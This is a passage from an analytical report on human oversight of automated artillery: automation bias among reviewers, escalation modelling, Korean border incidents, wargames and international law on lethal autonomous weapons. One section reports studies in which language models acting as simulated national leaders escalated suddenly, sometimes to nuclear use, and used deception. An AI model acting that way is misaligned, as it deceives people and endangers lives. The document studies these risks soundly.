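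The results can also be read as evidence that a well-designed review catches errors that machines miss. When the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets rarely abandoned a correct identification, even with only seconds to decide. The experiments may also underrate human reviewers, because they allowed only two answers. Participants could not report that the aircraft was friendly but on fire, or that a school bus had stopped beside the target. A large part of the case for human review is that people can notice things no programmer anticipated.

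The two readings describe different working conditions more than different kinds of people. The same officer might catch most errors when reviewing ten nominations an hour with a movable camera, but hardly any when reviewing a hundred an hour from still pictures. An approval rule that specifies neither the evidence officers see nor their workload therefore does very little to ensure that they catch errors.

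### Which remedies work

Requiring supervisors to make their own judgment, independent of the software, has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the software's output and verify it themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before they see the software's advice, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust.

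The participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, but most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first is evidently not enough, so reviewers also need a way to re-examine the evidence, such as control of the drone's camera, and a rule that a disagreement stops the mission until someone resolves it.

Such a rule would also block many correctly identified targets. In the earlier example, the software misidentifies 20 targets in 1,000. If the reviewer judges each target independently and is right 84 per cent of the time, as Maven's human analysts reportedly were, the reviewer would stop about 17 of the 20 mistakes and about 157 of the 980 correct identifications. An army that cared only about speed would soon drop the rule. A second review of the 174 disputed cases would recover many of the correctly identified targets.

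Limiting the rate of nominations has the advantage of not depending on anyone's psychology. A cap of 90 an hour instead of 110 brings the delay back to two minutes without making the review less careful. The software can meet the cap by raising its confidence threshold, but it will then miss more real targets. Another weakness is that a commander under attack will want to lift the cap when the reviewer needs it most.

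A second reviewer reduces either delay or errors, depending on how the two divide the work. If they share one queue of 110 nominations an hour, each nomination takes about 38 seconds on average, including the full 30-second review. If the second reviewer rechecks everything the first has passed, this time rises to as much as 12 minutes. But if each reviewer independently caught three-quarters of the 20 errors, rechecking would leave only about one. For their judgments to be close to independent, the second reviewer should have different information and should not see the first reviewer's verdict.

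The evidence for showing supervisors how uncertain the software is is mixed. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while civilians of the same age treated the two almost alike. The cadets' response was sensible, but the descriptions misled them because the researchers had made both advisers equally unreliable. A confidence score that is accurate in summer but wrong in snow could mislead a careful officer in the same way.

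Explanations also take effort to read. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people supervising drones gave median workload ratings of 66 to 72.5 in the simpler scenarios and 84.5 to 86 when several events and explanations occurred together. The events themselves must account for part of that increase.

Training may explain the cadets' results, but a short course could lead people to rely on AI too much. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI were more likely to follow it than people with almost none. Practice with the software also carries a risk, because *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Trainees should therefore see the software fail and find out immediately when it has.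 This matters more as the software improves, because an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality is uneven.

### From volunteers to combat

These percentages should not be used to forecast mistaken artillery strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance on AI, criticises the field's dependence on online volunteers, who may make little effort. It also found that about a third of the studies it examined had only simulated the AI. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, most earlier work on moral advice from machines used brief encounters and dilemmas with two options.

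Officers might make more or fewer errors than the volunteers in these experiments. They know the equipment, can ask questions over the radio and will have to live with the result, but they may also be exhausted, frightened and under orders to hurry. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, whereas a reviewer of good software might see one error in fifty nominations and stop expecting any. In the study of drone explanations, online volunteers and experts showed similar automation bias, which is some evidence that volunteers' results apply to experts, but the task did not involve choosing targets.

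People's tendency to defer more when they are unsure and cannot check seems likely to hold in combat. The aircraft and drone-strike experiments tested this only when people received advice. Kahn and colleagues note that theirs couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who reviews only what the software has marked may never look at anything else.

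## Escalation in wargames, models and border incidents

The experiments on supervisors end with the decision to fire, but on a tense border the other side must then decide whether to fire back. No public record describes two automated batteries fighting each other, so the evidence comes from calculations, wargames and incidents in which the two Koreas exchanged fire under human command.

### How one false alarm could start a fight

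Suppose two armies face each other across a river, each with a counter-battery radar linked to an unmanned rocket launcher. The northern radar mistakes a flock of birds for an incoming shell, and the northern launcher fires at the spot the shell supposedly came from. The southern radar then tracks a real rocket, and the southern launcher fires back. After the first mistake, both systems correctly detect real fire and locate its source, so better sensors would not end the exchange.

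*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, points out that soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and can disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. A program follows its rule even when the commander would have wanted something else.

Leaders may also make that rule harsher during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders tightening their automated border defences during negotiations to look tough, until one violation triggers a response that causes the next violation. The scenario is hypothetical, but players in a RAND wargame, described below, also used their machines' settings to show resolve.

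The southern officers, meanwhile, have to work out whether anyone ordered the first rocket, but a malfunction and an attack look the same from across the river. A northern general can phone to say it was an accident, but might say that after a deliberate attack too. Opening the launcher's logs to inspection would be more convincing but could take days. If the north had publicly promised that an officer approves every shot, the southern officers might be even more inclined to believe that an accidental launch was ordered.

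An attacker could also cause the false alarm. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a missile warning in Northeast Asia would pass through sensors, automated processing and data links before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another place to interfere.

### A simple model of replies

Let *r* be the average number of salvos that each salvo provokes in reply. A false alarm leads to one salvo, then *r* replies on average, then *r*² replies to those, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the sum is finite:

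total salvos = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The last column of the table assumes that each salvo draws either one reply or none.

| Average replies per salvo (*r*) | Average total salvos | Chance of more than 20 salvos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% |
| 1 | No limit | 100% |

The expected number of salvos rises steeply as *r*, the average number of replies to each salvo, approaches 1. The average exchange is twice as long at 0.95 as at 0.9, and a handful of incidents would be too few to tell those values apart. *r* can also exceed 1. If three batteries track each incoming salvo and each has a 40 per cent chance of answering it, *r* is 1.2, and the two sides will have fired about 32 salvos on average after ten rounds of replies. An army could push *r* above 1 by buying more launchers, without relaxing any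 rule.

Human approval can prevent the first salvo if an officer recognises the false alarm, and it can lower *r* if officers refuse some replies. Suppose *r* is 0.9 when both sides fire automatically. If officers on both sides refuse half the replies, *r* falls to 0.45 and the average exchange falls from 10 salvos to fewer than 2. If only officers in the army that had the false alarm refuse half the replies, the average is about 3. (When the sides differ, the average number of salvos is (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 − *ab*), where *a* is the reply rate of the side that fired first and *b* is its opponent's.) In this example, restraint on one side achieves most of the reduction.

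Officers who approve every reply slow the exchange but don't change the total. Ten salvos take nine minutes if each reply takes one minute, and 90 minutes if each takes ten. The slower exchange gives a general time to phone the other side.

In the best-known case of a person stopping a false alarm, a Soviet early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack in 1983, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Michael Horowitz, who co-led the nine-country aircraft experiment, warns in the 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to doubt the machine.

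In the model, *r* never changes, all salvos are alike, ammunition never runs out and no reply destroys any guns. In a real exchange, destroyed guns and empty magazines would lower *r*, while deaths would probably raise it. There is no good estimate of *r* for any real border, so the model cannot forecast how long an exchange would last.

### Thirteen minutes in 2010

On 23 November 2010, South Korean forces fired into contested waters near Yeonpyeong, an island close to the disputed sea border with North Korea. A larger exercise, which the South called routine, was under way at the time. The North had warned that it would not tolerate the firing, and at 2:34 p.m. it began shelling the island. Jung (2010), in *Military under fire for passive responses*, reports that the North fired about 150 shells by 2:46 and another 20 between 3:12 and 3:29. The attack killed two marines and two civilians.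 The South began firing back after 13 minutes and fired 80 shells in all.

The attack on Yeonpyeong was unmistakable, but the marines still had to find the guns that were shelling them, and their counter-battery radar was not working properly. Only three of their six howitzers returned fire, because the shelling had damaged two and a dud shell had blocked another. *South Korea military defends response to attack* (Jack Kim, Reuters) quotes a marine colonel who said his men had located the target "in the midst of a rain of fire". Lawmakers from both the government and the opposition still thought the marines had responded too slowly.

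The delay probably did weaken the South's response. According to Jung's times, the reply began about a minute after the main barrage ended. Other accounts say the barrage lasted until 2:55, which fits the colonel's description better, but either way most of it had probably landed before the reply began. StrategyPage's *A Credibility Problem In South Korea* (2010), a commentary rather than an investigation, says that the North's rocket launchers had moved before the return fire arrived. A reply within two minutes might have caught them. But an automated launcher would still have needed a working radar, and with a faulty one it might have fired at the wrong place or not at all.

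StrategyPage also reports that South Korean generals had told parliament that the island's guns would promptly answer with three or four times as many shells. A political promise like this leaves a commander some discretion, but the same rule would be dangerous in software. In the model, if one side answers each salvo with three, the exchange has no limit unless the other side answers fewer than a third of the salvos it receives.

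Shell counts alone can mislead, though. In 2014 North Korea fired about 500 shells into the sea, and about 100 crossed the disputed border, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North, South Koreas exchange live fire across disputed maritime border*. South Korea fired back 300, which is also three for each shell that crossed, but it fired them into the water.

### Seventy-two minutes in 2015

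The alarm on 20 August 2015 was much more ambiguous. South Korea had recently resumed loudspeaker propaganda broadcasts at the land border. At 3:52 p.m. a South Korean radar picked up a trajectory that looked like a rocket's, according to a defence official in a Korean press report quoted by ROK Drop's *More Details Released About Cross-DMZ Fire Incident*. The Asan Institute's *Another 48 Hours*, a column by J. James Kim, instead describes a single 14.5-millimetre heavy machine-gun round that hit an empty hillside. Twenty minutes later the North fired a 76.2-millimetre gun. The column reports two rounds, while NK News reports three, fired towards South Korean troops.

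The South replied at 5:04, 72 minutes after the first round. Kim reports that it fired dozens of 155-millimetre shells at an uninhabited place 500 metres north of the border line and called them warning shots. A military spokesman told reporters that the North had fired twice, and Korean press coverage added that the North did not seem to have aimed at the loudspeakers. Officers had therefore assessed what had happened and what the North was aiming at, but the briefing came after the South fired and doesn't prove that they knew all this beforehand.

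The Peninsula's *South Korea fires rounds at North in response to shell* (2015) reports that the North did not return fire but threatened military action unless the South removed the loudspeakers within 48 hours. The South ordered about 2,000 residents to evacuate. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2015), North Korea denied firing at all and accused the South of firing 36 shells over a "non-existent" attack. The denial may well be false, but a northern officer who knew nothing of the earlier shots would have seen 36 shells arrive for no apparent reason.

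Even where those shells fell was uncertain at first. The Christian Science Monitor's same-day report, *Koreas trade artillery, rocket fire at border*, cited the South's defence ministry as saying they had landed on the northern launch site. A northern commander who believed this would have had a stronger reason to fire back.

A launcher set to fire automatically on radar detections could have fired within a minute or so of 3:52 at the suspected launch point of a suspected rocket, before a second volley could confirm the first. It might have killed soldiers. The South Korean officers aimed at empty ground, and that choice may have mattered more than the 72-minute delay. NK News concluded that neither side wanted open warfare. If that is right, the two armies might have avoided a war even after a quicker and more damaging reply, so the incident does not prove that the delay prevented one.

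### Wargames with autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore what happens when machines react faster than people. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had autonomous weapons. In its summary, RAND does not say whether the players were officers, officials or researchers. Their backgrounds could have affected how much freedom they gave their machines.

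Players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of those weapons then caused unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. Instead, the game led to human casualties, and after the first deaths "it was a different game", which in the model probably corresponds to a rise in *r*.

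The RAND team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A machine could misread the South Korean shells that landed on empty ground in 2015, for example. A northern officer could see that they had missed everything and might guess that the South had missed deliberately, whereas a counter-battery program would have registered 36 incoming shells and a launch point.

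This was one exploratory game, and people presumably had to decide how the imaginary machines behaved, so the result may partly reflect their expectations. The game is reasonable evidence that fast weapons could escalate a crisis in ways their owners didn't foresee, but it does not show how often this would happen.

Later games gave less cause for alarm. In early 2023 CSIS, another Washington think-tank, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial to test whether a rival power's level of AI changed how players behaved. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on their strategy. Random assignment makes this a better experiment than RAND's, but it tested how people react to a rival that might have AI, not to a launcher already firing at them. Even if leaders' strategy stays the same, they could still lose control of weapons that react within a minute.

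### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five large language models act as national leaders in simulated 14-day crises, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that study was prone to sudden, sometimes nuclear, escalation and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. It also cites a comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

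*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' answers.

The newer models in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) were no more restrained. Over more than 300 turns of simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash used deception, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every simulation in English, and examines whether prompts in another language, such as Japanese, can make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

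These results are only loosely relevant to fire-control software. A counter-battery program calculates a launch point and applies a rule that people wrote. It does not choose between negotiation and war, and its tendency to escalate depends on that rule. It also gives the same output each time it receives the same radar track, while a language model's answer can change when the scenario is reworded. The simulations would be more relevant if an army asked a language model whether to return fire, or let one assign weapons to targets, as Autenrieb and Ostermann proposed for missile interceptors.

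### Losing a machine instead of a crew

There is also a good argument that unmanned weapons make escalation less likely. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this "remote-controlled restraint". In War on the Rocks, he describes running nearly identical wargames in which the other side shot down an aircraft. He told some groups that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that the players were senior military officers. No team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. One player said, "If they shot our service members, we retaliate."

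This result is broadly consistent with a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive drone, and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) gives the absence of a crew as the main reason. President Trump said afterwards that he had prepared strikes and called them off at the last moment, so losing the drone did create some pressure to retaliate.

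Lin-Greenberg's comparison is the best experimental evidence on this question, but only part of it applies to artillery. If an enemy destroys an unmanned launcher, its owner has no dead crew to avenge. But the launcher's rockets may already have killed people on the other side, whose commanders will want to retaliate whether or not the launcher had a crew. Removing the crew therefore mainly reduces the pressure on the launcher's owner to retaliate.

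States may also take more risks with machines. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says governments are more willing to use drones in disputes because nobody is on board. In the model, lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 shortens the average exchange from 10 salvos to 2. But if armies then deployed enough unmanned launchers along borders to make false alarms five times as common, they would fire as many salvos in total as before.

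Better information could prevent some mistakes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could leave leaders less time to think, but suggests they could also give them more time and make military communications more reliable. In 2015 a drone over the suspected firing point might have shown within minutes whether a gun was there. An army that cuts detection from ten minutes to one can use the other nine to check what it has detected. This benefit comes from automating detection and checking, and doesn't require the launcher to fire by itself.

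Another reason for optimism, according to Horowitz, is that leaders dislike limiting their own options and armies want weapons that work. He is writing about nuclear weapons, and the argument is weaker for artillery because one mistaken salvo does far less damage. He also argues that countries have less reason to automate their nuclear forces dangerously if they are confident those forces would survive a first strike. The same may be true of guns. On Yeonpyeong, half the howitzers did not return fire, and a commander who expects such losses will want to shoot immediately. Better shelters for the guns would make it easier to wait.

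### Pauses, geographic limits and hotlines

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another worsened a stock market fall that erased about $1 trillion in value. Markets then introduced circuit breakers that can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends that armies learn from them. Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Nobody has the power to stop two hostile armies at once, as an exchange can stop all its traders.

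An army could still put a circuit breaker on its own launchers, such as a lock that engages after one automatic salvo and holds until an officer releases it. In the river example, the northern launcher would fire at the birds and lock, the southern one would reply, and the exchange would end after two salvos, even if the southern launcher had no lock. However, an enemy who knew about the lock could provoke one salvo and then attack while the launcher was locked. In 2010, a ten-minute lock would have lasted through most of the first barrage.

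Geographic limits are simpler. Software can block fire on targets near a town, or on any target across the border, unless an officer approves. The border rule would have prevented the exchange across the river. It would also rule out most automatic counter-battery fire in peacetime, because the enemy's guns are on the other side. That seems reasonable while nobody is fighting, but much less so once a war has started. Geographic limits also need a margin for error, in case a false satellite signal gives the launcher the wrong position.

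Hotlines are useful only if both sides want to calm the situation. The Koreas had a working telephone channel in August 2015, and the North used it to deliver its ultimatum. Hotlines can also be too slow for automated fire. If each automatic reply takes a minute, five more salvos can land during a five-minute call, so a hotline works much better if the launchers also pause.

Rivals could agree on some of these rules before a crisis. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, examined similar measures for CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Existing rules for ships and aircraft fit unmanned craft badly, and some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping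 a human lookout.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested Shugart's proposals in a wargame set in a future South China Sea crisis, with large numbers of unmanned craft on both sides. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. The reply model supports this conclusion because restraint on one side shortens the exchange.

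The case for unilateral restraint is weaker for artillery than for ships. Shugart argued that at sea the United States "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave safely anyway. By contrast, an artillery battery that waits for approval to fire while shells are landing may lose its guns. An army could require approval in peacetime and drop the requirement once a war began, but someone would then have to decide whether the first few salvos were a mistake or the start of a war.

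## Human control and responsibility in law

An army that dropped the approval requirement in wartime would still be bound by *international humanitarian law* (IHL), which limits how armies fight. IHL has no general rule that a person must approve each shot, but it requires several judgements about every attack, and some are hard to make if nobody is looking at the target.

### Three trucks near a farmhouse

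Suppose soldiers are unloading ammunition from the three trucks beside the barn, and a family lives in a farmhouse 80 metres away. A commander who wants to shell the trucks must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest version of these rules. The United States has not joined it but accepts the basic rules as customary law.

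*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. An enemy howitzer is one by nature. A farm truck becomes one by use when the army carries ammunition in it, and can lose that status when the army returns it to the farmer, but it looks the same from the air either way.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military targets such as trucks. The rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, so a strike that kills civilians may be lawful, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if no civilians die.

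*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the danger to civilians, and warning them when circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and the last chance to do so for each shell comes just before firing.

A commander can do part of this work before activating an automated system, but not all of it:

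| Judgement | What a commander can settle beforehand | What depends on the moment of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object military? | Most of it, for tanks and howitzers | Who is using the truck |
| Is the weapon accurate enough for this place? | Most of it, from tests and maps | Wind, jamming, the gun's true position |
| What is the target worth? | A rough value for a planned battle | Whether the battle has moved on |
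| Are civilians nearby? | An estimate from earlier observation | Who is in the yard or the house |
| Has anyone surrendered? | Nothing | Everything |

The Iraqis who waved bedsheets at a Navy drone in 1991 are an example of the case in the last row. The law protects people who clearly surrender, and no one entering settings that morning could have predicted when the Iraqis would surrender.

A commander's estimate becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose a yard is empty when the system is activated and civilians arrive at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that nobody has arrived is 98 per cent after five minutes, 61 per cent after two hours and 5 per cent after twelve. A commander could reasonably rely on the initial observation for five minutes, but not for a whole day.

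The software could also hold fire whenever it detects a person within, say, 150 metres. This replaces a difficult judgement about proportionality with a stricter rule that a program can follow, but the commander has to give up some lawful targets. The rule also protects only the people the software detects. Recognition software has trouble with small objects seen from the air, and a drone's camera cannot see people indoors.

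### One weapon system or three machines?

Lawyers also have to decide whether to judge each machine separately or the system as a whole. A drone that carries only a camera is not a weapon, a server cannot fire, and a remotely operated gun shoots at whatever coordinates it receives. If lawyers judged each machine separately, none would count as a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets, even if no person took part between the drone filming a target and the gun firing at it.

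Weapon systems spread over long distances have existed since at least the late 1950s. CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, the American air-defence network of that period, which collected reports from radars around the country, tracked aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators ordered the interception, and SAGE could later send updates directly to the weapons.

Diplomats have discussed the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, characterises such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. Together, the parts must be able to identify, select and engage a target with no human operator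 intervening in those tasks.

This wording fits the drone, the server and the gun well because it describes what the parts do together and does not require them to share a chassis. The draft adds that a system still meets the definition if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Under this definition, an official who typed "military trucks, 7 points" would therefore not have selected the farmer's trucks.

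Another version by the group's chair, which Sari (2026) quotes in a legal analysis of target selection, refers to weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Here "functionally integrated" describes the components instead of the whole combination, so an army's lawyer might argue that the drone and server are integrated with each other but the gun is separate. The argument seems weak, since the combination must still be able to engage the target, and only the gun can do that.

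The harder case is a person who takes part without knowing much, such as the gun commander who presses "fire" in the Ukrainian account of Kropyva-D. That commander intervenes in engaging the target, but perhaps not in identifying or selecting it. If any intervention puts the chain outside the characterisation, a country could avoid the label by having a soldier press a button.

A US Senate bill, S.4697, would use a different definition. Its text on GovInfo covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Because the definition uses "or" rather than "and", a chain that selects a target automatically might count even if a soldier fires the gun. But an ordinary guided missile also engages its target without further help, so such a definition needs exceptions.

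It is also unclear which machines count as part of the weapon. A server might connect forty guns and a hundred drones, and treating the whole network as one weapon would make it impossible to test. It would be more practical to follow one fire mission and include every machine that affected the choice of target or the aim. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and a review of the gun alone would miss an error that appears only when a particular recogniser supplies its targets.

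### What the experts changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had explained his last full draft at the previous day's session, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record but is clear on the main points.

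On the final day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation. A system's purpose or primary function does not matter. On this reading, if an unmanned launcher's software has one setting for fire with human approval and another for fire without it, an army probably couldn't avoid the label by leaving the second setting off. But many networks of drones and guns could fire automatically after a software update, and it would be strange to count all of them before such an update.

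The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they supply only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as a LAWS. By implication, people have chosen the targets if they specify "those three trucks", but not if they specify "any military truck in this district". This resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it leaves open the same question of what happens if a chosen formation scatters before the attack.

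The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had strongly recommended applying "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

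Italy later said that humans may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could plausibly include the limits a commander sets before activation, so the final wording does not clearly require anyone to watch the drone's video.

Several passages were removed from the December draft, including a paragraph instructing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties, so In den Bosch removed the paragraph.

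The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records complaints about other cuts. Brazil objected that the final report did not recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The December draft had banned the use of LAWS in those circumstances, which was probably its most important sentence for a gun that searches a district for twelve hours. The deletion removes an explicit statement about LAWS, but existing law still forbids indiscriminate attacks.

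Brazil, Mexico and Cuba also regretted the loss or weakening of language on predictability and traceability. Brazil said every earlier version had included such references. That seems overstated, since the December draft does not use those words. However, Human Rights Watch welcomed them in the draft under discussion on 1 September. If diplomats added them in 2026 and removed them within days of adoption, they probably disagreed sharply.

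France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters, and how accountability would work in practice. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against a "consensus spree" of deletions. The resulting text is still substantial because 128 countries with very different armies can now use one description of the weapons they are debating, but it is not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

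### Two more years

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate".

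This is more than the previous review conference achieved. In 2021 it gave the experts only ten days in the following year to consider proposals and possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The main obstacle is still that the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March, but they differ in how much further work they want. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate asked for more time to clarify how IHL applies, through specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states on their practice. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said LAWS could reduce civilian harm. It wants each state to decide what form human control takes, which would make a common standard nearly meaningless. The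 News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel alongside them as an opponent of binding rules and reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several meetings.

China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, neither of which commits it to a treaty. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law on these weapons, but China wanted that law to cover only their use. A ban on use alone would let a country build, store and sell them.

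The number of states that support a treaty depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, but voting for a resolution requires the least commitment. The News International reports that nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty in November. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, includes Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, although Ukraine is also trying to automate its artillery up to the decision to attack.

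Austria argues that without common rules, states will interpret the law differently. Singapore objects that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most capable weapons stayed out. Human Rights Watch suggests negotiating outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would get around the veto but not Singapore's objection. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty can still influence countries that stay out, for example by making a weapon harder to sell, but it may restrain them less the more threatened they feel.

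The International Committee of the Red Cross wants negotiations on a treaty in 2027. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to objects that are military "by nature". Under that rule, automated artillery could attack a howitzer even if the crew beside it might die, but not a farm truck carrying ammunition, because the truck is military only by use. This would remove many of the hardest judgements from the software. It would also give an enemy a reason to carry ammunition in farm trucks, which would endanger farmers whenever a human gunner chose the targets.

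### American policy without a new directive

The 25 January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 appears to still be in force. President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, and no replacement seems to have been publicly announced by early December.

The 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary legal review. It exempts some supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base or a crewed vehicle. This exemption might cover a launcher that destroys incoming rockets, but probably not one that fires at the enemy battery, because it is attacking a distant target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

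In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described lethal autonomous weapon systems as "not yet in widespread development". The Pentagon has since been preparing for more of them. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

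Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department may therefore set up a command to use these weapons before it publishes the revised rules for them.

### Who answers for the farmer's death

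Suppose the three trucks belonged to the farmer. At six in the morning, on a commander's order, a drone unit activated the automated system for twelve hours. Software supplied by a private company labelled the trucks as military. The week before, an official at headquarters had raised the value of trucks from 6 points to 7, which ranked them above an enemy mortar. At two in the afternoon, the gun fired and killed the farmer and his son.

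The law asks different questions about each party:

| Kind of responsibility | Who can bear it | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | A person | The person took part in a crime with the required intent or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish them |
| State responsibility | A state | Its forces broke an international obligation |
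| Product liability | A company | A defective product caused the harm |

A member of the drone unit who saw a civilian in the target area and ignored a working stop button could face a criminal charge. A soldier who missed the civilian because he was watching another screen would be much harder to prosecute. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a careless soldier has neither. Some tribunals have required less, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain attacks on civilians. Military discipline can also punish ordinary negligence, though usually lightly.

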